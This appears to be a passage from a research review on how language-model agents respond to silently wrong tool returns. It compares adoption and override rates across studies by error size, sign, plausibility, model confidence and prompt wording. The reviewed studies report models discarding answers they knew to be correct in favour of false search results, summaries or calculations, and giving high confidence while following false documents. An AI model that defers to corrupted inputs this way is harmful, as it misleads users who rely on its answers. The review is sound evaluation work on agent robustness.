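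The rates differ partly because the papers define noticing differently. Kraishan counts any response that treats the result as a problem, while Zhang and colleagues also require the agent to take a related step to fix it. Kraishan's 58.8% also includes the doubt that agents express in more than a quarter of fault-free trials. Subtracting that background rate leaves 32 percentage points, close to the top of the range in *RITE*.

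Another difference is that Kraishan's agents made the faulty call themselves and saw the result immediately, while those in *RITE* inherited somebody else's log, with a neutral explanation for each step, and may have assumed that someone had already dealt with any problems in it. The errors in *RITE* were probably also harder to spot, because Zhang and colleagues kept only substitutes that looked reasonable in context, whereas Kraishan's automatic changes could produce a fuel level higher than the tank allows.

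The gap between announced and silent failures is more consistent than the rates. It was 32.5 points in Kraishan's trials and between 24 and 33 points for every model in *RITE*. The two studies had very different designs, so their agreement on the gap is good evidence that error messages matter a great deal.

In *RITE*, the content of a wrong value still affected whether agents noticed it. They noticed 34.2% of the numbers that had moved into a neighbouring range but only 9.9% of the categories that were too broad or too narrow. Neither kind of error came with an error message, so agents that reacted only to messages would have treated them the same.

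### Wrong values that become inputs

An agent that accepts a wrong value may use it in later calls. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *PlanBench-XL*, a benchmark of 327 simulated retail tasks in which agents search a library of 1,665 tools for the ones they need. The benchmark can replace a needed tool with one that returns an error message, one that returns a wrong value without warning, or one that does a related but different job.

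Across four models, agents used the value from a silently failing tool as an input to a later call in 42.2% of cases. The rate was 55.9% for GPT-5.4 and 75.5% for Llama-3.3-70B. After an explicit error, the rate was 0%. Silent failures also reduced final accuracy more than either of the other two replacements.

The contrast between 42.2% and 0% supports the deference view less strongly than it appears to, because the 0% is almost inevitable. A message such as "endpoint unavailable" contains no order number or refund status for an agent to pass on. Some agents also continued on the failed route after an explicit error, searching for tools that would need the output they had failed to get.

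The 42.2% is more informative, although its meaning depends on what the wrong values looked like. Liu and colleagues describe them as superficially plausible, yet their own example is a refund status of "tuna". If agents often passed on values like that, the result would be hard to reconcile with the weighing view, since no sensible belief about refunds makes "tuna" a likely status. If they mostly passed on ordinary-looking values they couldn't check, that would fit both views. Because the 42.2% is a single rate for all silent failures, we can't tell from it which kind of value agents usually passed on.

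### Adoption with three kinds of tool

Yang and colleagues measured adoption directly, in 14 models and with three tools. In the web search test, agents answered 418 factual questions using search results that contained a planted false answer. The second tool was a sub-agent, another language model that the agent can give part of a task. Agents used it to summarise documents they could not read themselves, and it returned a five-sentence summary in which one main claim was false. For example, it said that the Transformer, a neural network design built on a mechanism called attention, relied on convolution, an older technique. The third tool, a code executor, ran 300 calculations and returned the scaled numbers described earlier. None of these results came with an error message.

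The table gives the results for the plausible wrong values, which in the code executor means the milder of the two ranges.

| Tool | Mean accuracy without the tool | Mean adoption rate | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 41.1% (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | 83.4% (GPT-5.4 nano) |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 22.5% (Gemma 4 31B) | 61.4% (Gemma 4 12B) |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 4.9% (Muse Glimmer 30B) | 60.4% (GPT-5.4 nano) |

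Larger models also accepted false values. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the false answer in 49% to 59% of cases on a subset of 90 search questions. Another 54 tasks required six models to combine tools by looking up a literary fact and then using it in a calculation. The models solved more than 98% of these tasks when the returns were correct. When both returns were corrupted, they solved 26.2% if the fact came from a sub-agent and 19.8% if it came from search.

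These rates are high, and many of the adopted values replaced answers that the models could give correctly on their own. But the rates vary too much to be explained by format alone. Muse Glimmer adopted 67.7% of the false search answers and only 4.9% of the false calculations, though both arrived as normal returns. Turning on extended reasoning lowered adoption in two Qwen models for all three tools. For search, the smaller model's rate fell from 81.9% to 63.1%. This is some reason not to read too much into Kraishan's finding that reasoning models notice less.

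Models' accuracy without the tool explains part of the variation. They calculate better than they recall facts, and they adopted fewer wrong calculations than wrong facts. The sub-agent doesn't fit this pattern. Models knew the documents least well, yet they adopted the sub-agent's false claims less often than false claims from search. This may be because an agent shortening a summary can drop a false claim without doubting it.

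### The same wrong number from a tool and from a user

The most direct test of the deference view keeps the false content the same and changes only how it reaches the model. Yang and colleagues ran this test on six models, presenting the content through a tool call, in a user message, or under the heading "Context:" in the prompt.

| Adoption rate | Through the tool | Stated by the user | Under a context heading |
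|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Sub-agent | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Code executor | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

For calculations, models adopted a wrong number from the code executor more than 20 times as often as the same number from a user. All six models adopted the user's number less often, and GPT-5.4 mini's adoption rate fell from 48.8% to zero. Adoption did not drop comparably for search results and summaries, and for search the context heading raised it.

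When the user stated a correct result, the models answered about 97% of the problems correctly, compared with about 86% when they had no number. They apparently made some use of correct numbers while rejecting nearly all the wrong ones, as they would if they compared the stated value with their own calculation. With the code executor, the same models often failed to make that comparison or did not act on it.

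This is the best evidence for deference to tools, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions differed in other ways. The most important difference may be the instructions. The prompt with the executor told models, "Use the tool to solve the problem", while the prompt without a tool told them, "Solve the problem yourself". Yang and colleagues say that the user and context conditions for search used the prompt without a tool, but they don't say which prompt those conditions used for calculations. If it was also the one without a tool, models rejected the user's number partly because they were told to work out the answer themselves. The two search prompts differ only in the line that describes the tool, so the instructions could not have created a similar gap for search.

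Checking was also harder with the executor because it applied the same error factor every time, so a second calculation, even with another formula, seemed to confirm the first. A model that read the number in a user's message had no executor, so it had to do any check itself.

Finally, the change of presentation altered the apparent source for calculations but hardly for the other tasks. The user introduced the search results with "Here's what I found online", so they were still web results. The summaries came with the explanation that someone had looked into the documents, which is much like receiving them from a sub-agent. But the executor's number was the output of a program the model had written itself, while the user's number had no stated source. A careful person would trust the executor's number more than the user's, and would trust web results about equally whoever pasted them in.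 All three rows of the table fit that pattern.

### Whether the tool label itself carries authority

Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, separated the label from the content in a much simpler task. Claude Opus 5 had to choose one of three colour codes for an item with a meaningless name, or abstain. The model had no prior knowledge of the item, and the only relevant information was a false claim Bronder planted in the conversation.

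| Study | Where the false claim appeared | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (exploratory) | Nowhere | 0 of 24 |
| 1 | In an earlier message by the model | 0 of 22 |
| 1 | In a tool return | 14 of 24 |
| 1 | In a tool return with extra fields, one marking it "unchecked" | 15 of 24 |
| 2 (preregistered) | In an earlier message by the model | 0 of 24 |
| 2 | In a tool return | 7 of 24 |
| 3 (preregistered) | In a tool return | 57 of 60 |
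| 3 | In plain text in the user's message | 60 of 60 |

A claim was probably more believable when the prompt had presented the text containing it as evidence for the task, whether or not that text was labeled as a tool return. The first two studies seem to show that a tool return itself makes a claim more believable, but in both of them the tool return was the record the model had been prompted to retrieve, while the earlier message was just a remark in the conversation. In the third study, Bronder announced two records in advance, one in a tool return and one in plain text, and varied which of them contained the claim. The tool return then no longer had an advantage.

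Plain text was already at 100% in the third study, so the study could not have found an advantage for tool returns and doesn't prove that the label has no effect. The rate for tool returns also halved between the first study and its replication four days later, for unknown reasons. More fundamentally, Opus 5 had no reason to think the claim was false, so using it may have been the sensible way to complete the task. The experiments show how readily a model accepts a claim when it has no belief of its own, much like an agent looking up an account balance, but not whether a tool label can overcome an existing belief.

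The "unchecked" marking came with nine other new fields, so its own effect is unclear. With the new fields, the model accepted false claims about as often as before, but it chose the right code in only 3 of 12 cases where the record was correct, down from 11 of 12 without them. In a separate run that offered a reliable checking tool, Opus 5 used the tool in all 144 conversations and adopted no false codes.

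### The reply that deference is a high assumed reliability

A defender of the weighing view can accept nearly all of these results. In the earlier calculation, the odds that a tool is right depend on both its reliability, *r*, and how plausible the value is. A model that assumes a very high *r* will almost always follow the tool, so it will seem not to be weighing anything.

The effect is strongest when the model also allows, as before, a 5% chance that its own estimate is worthless. For a value far from that estimate, the formula then reduces to:

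odds that the tool is right ≈ [*r* / (1 − *r*)] × 0.05

| Assumed reliability *r* | Odds that the tool is right | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 to 1 | 17% |
| 0.95 | 0.95 to 1 | 49% |
| 0.99 | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| 0.999 | 50 to 1 | 98% |

A working Python interpreter gets far fewer than one calculation in a thousand wrong, while the models in Yang and colleagues' study got about one in seven wrong by themselves. A model that knew this should trust the interpreter even when the result surprises it. For a number that a user mentions without a source, an *r* of 0.8 might be reasonable, and the same model should then reject the same surprising number. So the gap between 40.2% and 1.8% could come from two sensible estimates of reliability. (The calculation doesn't cover results with the wrong sign, which a model can often rule out just by looking at the problem.)

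Some value of *r* can explain almost any adoption rate, so this reply is empty without evidence that models adjust *r* when they learn something about the source. Yang and colleagues tested this by attaching reliability labels to corrupted search results and telling six models to consider the labels.

| Label on the search results | Adoption rate |
|---|---|
| None | 75.4% |
| Reliability 0.10 | 71.5% |
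| Reliability 0.95 | 73.7% |
| Low | 70.3% |
| High | 74.9% |

The adoption rates for a source that is right 10% of the time and one that is right 95% of the time differ by about two points, which could be chance, even though the less accurate source should persuade far less often. The labels "Low" and "High" made a more reliable but also small difference. Similarly, Guo and colleagues found that small models still moved towards a hint from a source with a stated accuracy of zero.

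The test is not entirely fair to the weighing view, because every result in a search carried the same label and the models had no better source to turn to. On questions they could not answer themselves, a doubtful answer may have been the best available. But these six models answered about half of the questions correctly without a tool. When the label was 0.10, they should have kept their own answers on many of those, and adoption should have fallen by much more than four points. If models use an estimate of reliability, it seems to depend mostly on the kind of tool and very little on what they are told about it. An operator who hopes a warning label will make an agent careful is then hardly better off than if the agent simply deferred to the tool.

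However high the assumed reliability *r*, "11" cannot be a German chancellor, so a model that weighs what it reads should never accept that answer. A model that only defers should accept it as readily as the name of a former chancellor. Yang and colleagues' agents adopted such unrelated answers in 12.6% of cases, which fits neither prediction.

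## Which kinds of deviation are noticed

The weighing view predicts that models accept fewer wrong values as the error grows, while the deference view predicts that size hardly matters. Testing these predictions requires a measure of size that matches what models respond to, but the obvious measures can give different results. For example, replacing 123 with −123 changes the value by 246 but adds only one character.

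### Changed characters in a broken calculator

Sun and colleagues compared several measures in their 2024 study of a broken calculator. The five models they used (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Cohere's Command-R and Command-R+) are long outdated, so the pattern of their mistakes is more interesting than how many they made.

Each of the 300 equations combined three random whole numbers by addition, subtraction or multiplication, as in 9 × (20 + 7). The numbers lay between −20 and 20 in the easy equations and between −1,000 and 1,000 in the hard ones. If the correct answer was 25, the calculator might replace a digit (21), add or drop digits (205), or flip the sign (−25). Half of the outputs were correct, and models had to accept or reject each one. With a plain prompt, Command-R judged 62% of the outputs correctly, while GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 each judged 92% correctly.

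Models rejected wrong outputs more often when more characters had changed, but not when the numerical difference was larger. Sun and colleagues took this as support for the idea that language models memorise strings of digits instead of doing arithmetic.

The models differed in which errors they spotted best: flipped signs for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, added or dropped digits for GPT-3.5 and Command-R, and a wrong last digit for Command-R+. Most of the models caught a wrong last digit more easily than a wrong digit elsewhere. All five rejected far fewer errors when the correct answer was above a million.

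Distance alone doesn't easily explain the result for last digits, because a wrong last digit is usually the smallest numerical error possible. Sun and colleagues suspect that the result is related to how models split numbers into tokens. Another possible reason is that last digits are easy to check. The answer to 9 × (20 + 7) must end in 3, because 9 × 7 is 63. This check rules out 247, which is less than 2% away from the correct 243, but not 253, which is 4% away.

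### Characters or orders of magnitude?

The comparison may understate how well numerical size predicts whether a model rejects an error, because Sun and colleagues measured size as an absolute difference. If 25 becomes 205, the error is 180. If 412,345,678 becomes 412,945,678, the error is 600,000, which is over 3,000 times as large but only 0.15% of the answer. Large answers therefore produce most of the large differences. Models also missed the most errors on large answers, which could hide a tendency to reject errors that are large in proportion to the answer.

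The count of changed characters may itself have worked as a rough measure of proportion. Replacing a digit or flipping a sign changes one character. Only adding or dropping digits can change more than one, and each added digit makes a number about ten times larger. If the researchers followed this scheme strictly, every output with two or more changed characters was off by a factor of around a hundred or more. (Their own example of 119 for 123 changes two digits, so the scheme may have been looser than that.)

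Later work suggests that models respond to both the characters that differ between two numbers and the proportion by which the numbers differ, with the proportion mattering more. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, how similar the numbers were in every pair from 0 to 999. They then tried to predict the answers from different measures of distance between the numbers.

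| Measure of distance | Share of the variation in similarity ratings explained |
|---|---|
| Changed characters only | 21% |
| Difference on a logarithmic scale only | 61% |
| Changed characters and absolute difference | 57% |
| Changed characters and logarithmic difference | 73% |

Absolute difference and characters together explained less than the logarithmic scale did alone. This supports the suspicion that Sun and colleagues used the wrong measure of numerical size.

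The number of changed characters still influenced models' similarity ratings somewhat, even when Marjieh and colleagues stated that the inputs were whole numbers. They also asked models to pick the concentration closest to a target, with options such as 231 and 357 for a target of 331. The right choice is 357, which is only 26 away, but models were led to wrong answers by options like 231, which shares two of the target's three digits. A model with this bias might treat a harmless price change from 1,499 to 1,502, which alters three characters, as more suspicious than a corruption to 7,499, which alters one. Rating similarity is a different task from spotting errors, so the bias may differ in size for tool returns.

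### From one percent to a hundredfold

Yang and colleagues tested a much wider range of errors with their code executor. They drew the sizes evenly on a logarithmic scale, so half of the errors in the milder range (1% to 100%) were below 10%, and half of those in the harsher range (101% to 10,000%) were off by a factor of more than 11.

From the milder to the harsher errors, the typical factor rose from about 1.1 to 11, but the mean adoption rate fell only from 35.5% to 24.5%. On problems that models could solve without the tool, the rate fell from 33.5% to 22.7%. The sign had a much stronger effect. Among the milder errors, models adopted 56.3% of those that kept the correct sign and 14.7% of those that reversed it, a difference almost four times as large as the overall drop from milder to harsher errors.

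Yang and colleagues do not split the harsher errors by sign or sort the errors into finer bins, but their totals can be used to estimate how often models adopted values that had the correct sign but were off by a factor of two to a hundred. Exactly half of the problems have a reversed sign, so the 24.5% adoption rate for harsher errors is the average of the rates for correct and reversed signs. If models never adopted a harsh error with a reversed sign, they adopted 49.0% of those with the correct sign. If they adopted the reversed ones as often as they did among mild errors (14.7%), the rate for the correct sign was 34.3%. The actual rate probably lies between these two figures, which are 7 to 22 percentage points below the 56.3% for mild errors with the correct sign.

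These averages hide large differences between models.

| Model | Mild errors | Harsh errors | Mild errors, correct sign | Mild errors, reversed sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8.3% | 0.7% | 16.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20.4% | 5.8% | 40.9% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 48.4% | 37.6% | 73.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 60.4% | 54.7% | 77.1% | 43.8% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 4.9% | 4.8% | 6.9% | 2.9% |
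| Mean of 14 models | 35.5% | 24.5% | 56.3% | 14.7% |

The four Gemini and Gemma models adopted at least two thirds fewer harsh errors than mild ones, as expected under the weighing view. The four GPT models adopted only 9% to 18% fewer. The most extreme case is GPT-5.4 nano, which gets 93.6% of these calculations right by itself but still adopted more than half of the harsh errors. By the same reasoning as above, it probably adopted at least 66% of the harsh errors that had the correct sign, which is close to what we would expect from plain deference.

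### Errors that break a simple rule

The type of calculation also made a large difference. Across all models, agents adopted 13.0% of mild errors in addition and 57.1% in logarithms, although the factors came from the same range. Part of this gap could reflect how easily a model can rule out a wrong sign, but when the sign was correct, models still adopted 20.5% of wrong sums and 64.4% of wrong products.

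Gemma 4 31B adopted no mild errors in addition but 48.0% of them in exponentiation (raising one number to the power of another). About half of the mild errors in exponentiation had a reversed sign, and the model adopted none of those, so it must have adopted more than nine in ten of the others. The tool's returns had the same format and range of errors in both operations. The difference was presumably how precisely the model could estimate the answer, since adding two numbers is much easier than raising 7.3 to the power of 8.1.

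Powers also help to explain why a wrong sign stands out. Every power in the test had a positive base, so a negative result is impossible whatever the numbers are. Seven of the 14 models adopted between 48% and 50% of the wrong powers, as would happen if they rejected every negative value and accepted nearly every positive one.

Logarithms can be negative, so models need an extra step to work out the correct sign. GPT-OSS-120B, one of OpenAI's open models, accepted every wrong logarithm, including those with a reversed sign, but only 50.0% of the wrong powers. It seems to have caught negative values when a familiar rule excluded them and otherwise accepted what the tool returned.

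### When models overlook a minus sign

In fact-checking, a reversed sign is one of the hardest errors for models to catch. Aarnes and Setty (2025), in *NumPert*, had models compare claims with written evidence and label each claim true or false. They changed the numbers in true claims so that the evidence contradicted the claims. When they replaced a number with a random one of the same length, such as 423,823 for 100,000, the main models correctly labelled 79% to 97% of the claims false. When they changed a percentage such as 4% to −4%, the models correctly labelled only 25% to 63% false.

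The minus sign made little difference to GPT-5. The model labelled 33% of the claims with a wrong minus sign as false, compared with 24% of the unaltered true claims. The test of minus signs used only 51 claims, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap between minus signs and random numbers is too large to be due to chance.

The likely reason is that the sign is part of the answer in a calculation, while writers usually express a decrease in words. A reader may therefore take a stray minus sign in prose for a dash or a redundant mark. For example, most people would understand "Sales fell by −4%" as a fall of 4%, though the sentence is strictly wrong.

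Models can catch more wrong minus signs when the prompt shows that the sign matters. When Aarnes and Setty added examples of altered claims to the prompt, the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 88% of the wrong minus signs, up from 59%. Some of this increase came from a greater tendency to label any claim false, since the share of unaltered true claims that it labelled false also rose, from 28% to 37%.

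Models can also miss a reversed direction when it is stated in words. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older models reviewed manuscripts with 145 known errors. The better one, Pixtral-Large, found 67% of the invalid statistical claims when given only the text, but neither model found any of the reversed trends.

The number of characters changed can't explain both sets of results. It fits the fact-checking study, where a random number alters most of the digits and a minus sign adds only one character. But with the code executor, models accepted wrong values less often when a minus sign was added than when the error was made ten times larger.

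### Wrong names in search results

For search results, Yang and colleagues planted three kinds of false answer, and all 14 models adopted them in the same order.

| Planted answer | Example | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar real answer | a former German chancellor for the current one | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Invented name or implausible number | "Teslan Fengrave" for the chancellor; 54543 for the year 1971 | 36.9% | 26.8% |
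| Correct answer to an unrelated question | "11" for the chancellor | 12.6% | 6.6% |

It is hard to define a single scale of plausibility that produces this order, even though the results resemble another dose-response curve, with adoption falling as the answers get less plausible. Models adopted invented answers, such as Teslan Fengrave, almost three times as often as unrelated ones, although the unrelated answers are all real and each is the right answer to some question. A model that checked whether a name or number was familiar should adopt the unrelated answers more often.

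Whether the answer is of the right type explains the order better. A "who" question calls for a person, and Teslan Fengrave at least sounds like one. Rejecting "11" only requires understanding the question, while rejecting the name requires knowing who the chancellor is and being confident that nobody new has taken office since the model's training. The weighing view can account for this if a model assigns some probability to unfamiliar people and almost none to a number. A rule that only compares the returned answer with the model's own would treat the name and "11" alike, because neither matches.

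If type is the main factor, it could also explain why models accepted unrelated answers at all. Yang and colleagues took these from other questions in the same set, so some must have been of the right type by chance, such as one year in place of another. If 15% of the unrelated answers were of the right type, and models adopted those as often as the similar real answers, they would account for 10 of the 12.6 percentage points. Yang and colleagues do not report adoption by type, so this is a guess. Their invented answers present a similar problem, because they include both believable names and absurd numbers like 54543, which models may have treated very differently.

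Whether an agent notices a wrong value also depends on the surrounding text. Search results are easy to rewrite so that they fit an invented politician, but hard to rewrite so that they fit a chancellor called "11". Agents were easily misled when the text was coherent and they could not check the source. In a further test, a sub-agent read a long document and returned a report of eight to ten sentences, with one decisive sentence supporting a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Seven models adopted that answer in 94.7% of cases on average. They did so in 91.9% of cases even on questions they had answered correctly without the document, though with four options some of those correct answers must have been guesses.

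Adoption rates can differ between corruption grades for reasons other than plausibility. In the main sub-agent test, agents adopted 40.1% of false claims that replaced a true one and 27.3% of those that the summary merely added. The added claims may have been just as believable, but they were easier to leave out of a shortened summary than a claim that had replaced the main finding.

### Plausible and absurd passages

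Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) varied plausibility more directly in *Task Matters*, using whole passages. They first established what each model believed by asking it the same question in several ways. Then they gave it a passage that agreed with this belief, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model believes that a boulder made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a passage that attributes them to the gravity of Mars is a plausible contradiction, and one that attributes them to a dance party is an absurd one.

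In one task, models had to answer multiple-choice questions from their own knowledge and ignore an accompanying passage. GPT-5.2 gave its original answer in 89.2% of cases when the passage agreed with it, 71.8% when the passage was absurd, and 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted it. Relative to passages that agreed, plausible contradictions lowered this rate about three times as much as absurd passages did. This is good evidence that models judge a passage's content, since a model that merely deferred to the passage would have followed both kinds equally.

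Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from these figures. The plausible passages came from datasets of questions with more than one defensible answer, so GPT-5.2 may have had good reason to change its answer, even if doing so broke the instruction. The absurd passages were rewrites by GPT-4o, so they may have differed from the plausible ones in style as well as plausibility.

The effect also depended on the task. When Sun, Bai and Dredze told models to answer only from the passage, the models showed no strong preference for plausible passages over absurd ones. In a third task, models had to report the conflict between a passage that matched their own knowledge and one that contradicted it, and they scored 2 to 13 points higher when the contradicting passage was absurd. So plausibility seems to matter most when a model is supposed to use its own knowledge, much as a looser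 prompt made GPT-4 more selective in ClashEval. An agent told to use a tool is closer to the task of answering only from the passage, where absurdity does less to keep a model from accepting a wrong value.

### How much of the dose-response claim remains

There is good evidence that models accept fewer wrong values as the errors grow. ClashEval found this for values in documents, and all 14 models in Yang and colleagues' study adopted fewer harsh errors than mild ones from the code executor, although the difference was very small for Muse Glimmer.

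More recent models also seem to catch large errors more easily. In *MedPhysBench*, Nusrat (2026) asked 12 models to check calculations for radiation treatment and related work. Half of the calculations contained a planted error, and most of these errors were large. Five models caught at least 96.7% of the errors and raised false alarms on no more than 4% of the correct calculations. But many of the errors were easy to catch, since a checker that did no calculation would have found 37% of them with 5% false alarms.

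Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models, sometimes accepted a smaller error. Nusrat left out a correction for the patient's distance from the radiation source, which in one example made the machine setting 3% too high. When the model saw only the final result, it accepted 6 of 20 such errors, even though it had included the correction in all 20 of its own calculations. The prompt told it to look for mistakes and stated the tolerance, so an instruction to trust the number can't explain this. But leaving out this correction is also a natural mistake, so the error's small size may not be the only reason the model accepted it.

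The evidence is much weaker for a typical rate of decline across models and tasks. When errors were harsh instead of mild, Gemini 3.7 Flash's adoption of wrong values fell by more than 90%, while GPT-5.4 nano's fell by less than 10%. The rate also depends on how researchers measure the error.

The kind of problem affects how often models accept wrong values as much as the size of the error does. Yang and colleagues also planted mild errors with the correct sign in 871 mathematical word problems. GPT-5.4 nano adopted 27.8% of them, compared with 77.1% in bare calculations, and Gemma 4 12B adopted 1.7%, compared with 40.7%. The word problems may have involved easier operations, or the story may have made a wrong result look odd. An acceptance curve from bare calculations would have greatly overstated how often these two models accept the same errors in word problems.

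## Whether a model's confidence protects it

If models weigh a tool's value against their own answer, they should accept wrong values more often when they are less confident. ClashEval found this pattern using token probabilities, though it was often weak. Studies from 2026 test the idea with newer models and other measures of confidence, such as the model's rating of its own certainty or whether it can answer without the tool.

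### Stated confidence

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* tested six models, counted as eight because two ran both with and without extended reasoning. Each answered 200 factual questions, half about very well-known subjects and half about very obscure ones. In the main condition, the conversation already contained the model's own answer when the user mentioned a source that gave a false answer. The model then reasoned step by step, rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and gave a final answer.

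On obscure facts, models with lower confidence ratings followed the false source more often. The regression coefficient was −0.475, so each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of following the source by about 0.62. For example, a model that followed it 80% of the time at a rating of 1 would do so about 37% of the time at a rating of 5. The correlations for each model across all conditions were much weaker.

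| Model | Correlation between stated confidence and following the document |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | −0.230 |
| GPT-4o | −0.227 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.223 |
| DeepSeek V3 | −0.218 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.213 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −0.156 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.022 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | +0.012 |

Even a correlation of −0.230 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in a model's decisions. But the table probably understates the relation, because it includes a condition in which models had to answer only from the document. In that condition, a high rating meant trust in the document, and nearly every answer followed it. With that condition excluded, the correlation on obscure facts was −0.726 for GPT-4o and −0.587 for Claude. The scale was also too coarse for some models. Gemini chose 5 in 91% of its responses, so its ratings varied too little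 to predict much.

Claude's correlation is near zero because the relation reverses in some conditions. The paper attributes the reversal to prompts that told models to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. Claude often followed the document anyway and gave a high rating. Those prompts can't fully explain the reversal, since the correlation of −0.587 for obscure facts already includes them. The reversal must come mostly from the famous facts or from the condition in which models answered only from the document.

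The timing of the rating is a more serious problem, because the model gave it after reading the false claim and writing out its reasoning. The rating may therefore reflect a decision the model had nearly made rather than how sure it was beforehand. On obscure facts, models did give higher ratings when they had known the answer at the start, but prior knowledge explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings.

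### Popular facts and earlier commitments

A fact's popularity is a cruder sign of a model's confidence, but one that the false document can't affect. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) sorted 450 questions into three equal groups by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. This assumes that models have read more about popular subjects and know them better.

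When a single false sentence preceded the question, the popularity of the question's subject hardly mattered, except for Llama 4 Maverick. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence in 99.1% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 97.6%. GPT-5.5 could answer 62.0% of the questions by itself, so the false sentences must have changed at least 97% of its correct answers. Llama 4 Maverick followed 94.7% of the false sentences about the least popular subjects but only 72.0% of those about the most popular.

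Jeripity Venkata argues that nothing in this set-up prompts the model to use its own knowledge, so acceptance depends on the quality of the document. The experiment can't confirm this because it didn't vary document quality. The models may also have accepted the stated fact simply because a user who states a fact and then asks about it seems to want an answer based on it.

Popularity mattered more when the conversation already contained the model's own answer and the user then said that a new source disagreed.

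| Share of false answers followed after commitment | Least popular third | Middle third | Most popular third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3% | 88.0% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 86.0% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 97.3% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4% | 52.0% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6% | 78.7% | 53.8% |

In a regression on the logarithm of page views, the odds of following the false answer fell by 31% to 40% with each one-unit increase (2.7 times as many views, if the logarithm is natural). The effect is doubtful for Gemini because it loses statistical significance when the analysis includes answers that matched neither side. For the other four models, the result fits the claim that firmer knowledge protects a model from accepting false answers.

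It is less clear that commitment itself caused the resistance, because the user's message also announced a disagreement. When the user instead sent one message that said "You said" followed by the model's answer and then the false sentence, without mentioning a disagreement, GPT-5.5 still followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time. But Kumaran and colleagues found that models become more confident in an answer when they can see they gave it, so commitment could have contributed.

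Instructions had a much larger effect than popularity. In a smaller test with 100 questions, all five models followed the false document every time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini followed it in 6% to 12% of cases, Llama in 51% and DeepSeek in 71%. With that instruction, all five followed it less often on popular subjects.

An agent usually hasn't committed to an answer when it calls a tool, and nothing warns it of a conflict. Its situation is therefore closer to the case with a single false sentence, where popularity protected only Llama.

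### How often models give up correct answers

*MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) tested the same conflict with tool returns. Each model answered 542 factual questions without a tool, then saw a completed tool call whose return was either right or wrong. Four small instruction-tuned models kept a correct answer after a wrong return in only 6.5% to 17.1% of cases. A 70-billion-parameter model, about eight times as large, did so in 21%.

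Varlamov and colleagues found that in two of four model families, models still ranked the correct answer near the top internally when they followed a wrong tool value. Having the answer available was evidently not enough to keep them from accepting the error.

Yang and colleagues found that more capable models also give up correct answers. The four GPT models they tested solved 85% to 94% of the calculations without the code executor, but adopted its wrong values on 49% to 60% of the problems they could solve. Other models were just as good at the calculations but adopted the wrong values far less often.

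| Model | Solved without the tool | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 93.6% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 93.1% | 49.1% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 93.0% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 91.1% | 17.0% |

A model's overall ability is therefore a weak predictor of whether it will keep a correct answer when a tool returns a wrong value. Any given model does seem less likely to accept a wrong value on questions it can answer on its own. Comparing override rates with adoption rates understates this effect, because the adoption rate includes those questions. Excluding them gives a rough estimate of the adoption rate on questions the model can't answer.

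| Tool | Correct without the tool | Override rate | Estimated adoption on the other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 56.4% | about 82% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 26.8% | about 45% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 33.5% | about 47% |

These estimates suggest that models adopt wrong values 14 to 26 percentage points less often when they can answer correctly without the tool. The estimates use averages over 14 models, so they could be off by several points. Even with this reduction, models still replace many correct answers with wrong ones. In the smaller search test with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, override rates were between 33% and 40%.

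### Knowing the answer or being able to check it

The results for different calculations suggest that being able to check a value cheaply matters more than being able to produce the right answer.

| Operation | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| Remainder after division | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Division | 36.6% | 36.4% |
| Multiplication | 42.7% | 42.1% |
| Exponentiation | 48.0% | 43.8% |
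| Logarithm | 57.1% | 57.7% |

If a model can solve every problem, the two rates are equal by definition because they cover the same runs. This seems to have happened for many models, since the two rates are identical for all 14 models on remainders and for nine of them on logarithms. The nearly equal columns therefore don't establish that knowing the answer makes no difference.

GPT-5.4 mini apparently solved all the additions and logarithms without the tool, yet it adopted 18.7% of the tool's wrong sums and 98.7% of its wrong logarithms. The model's ability to find the answer can't explain that gap. A more likely reason is that a sum takes one step to check, while a logarithm to three decimal places takes many, and even a wrong sign is harder to spot in a logarithm.

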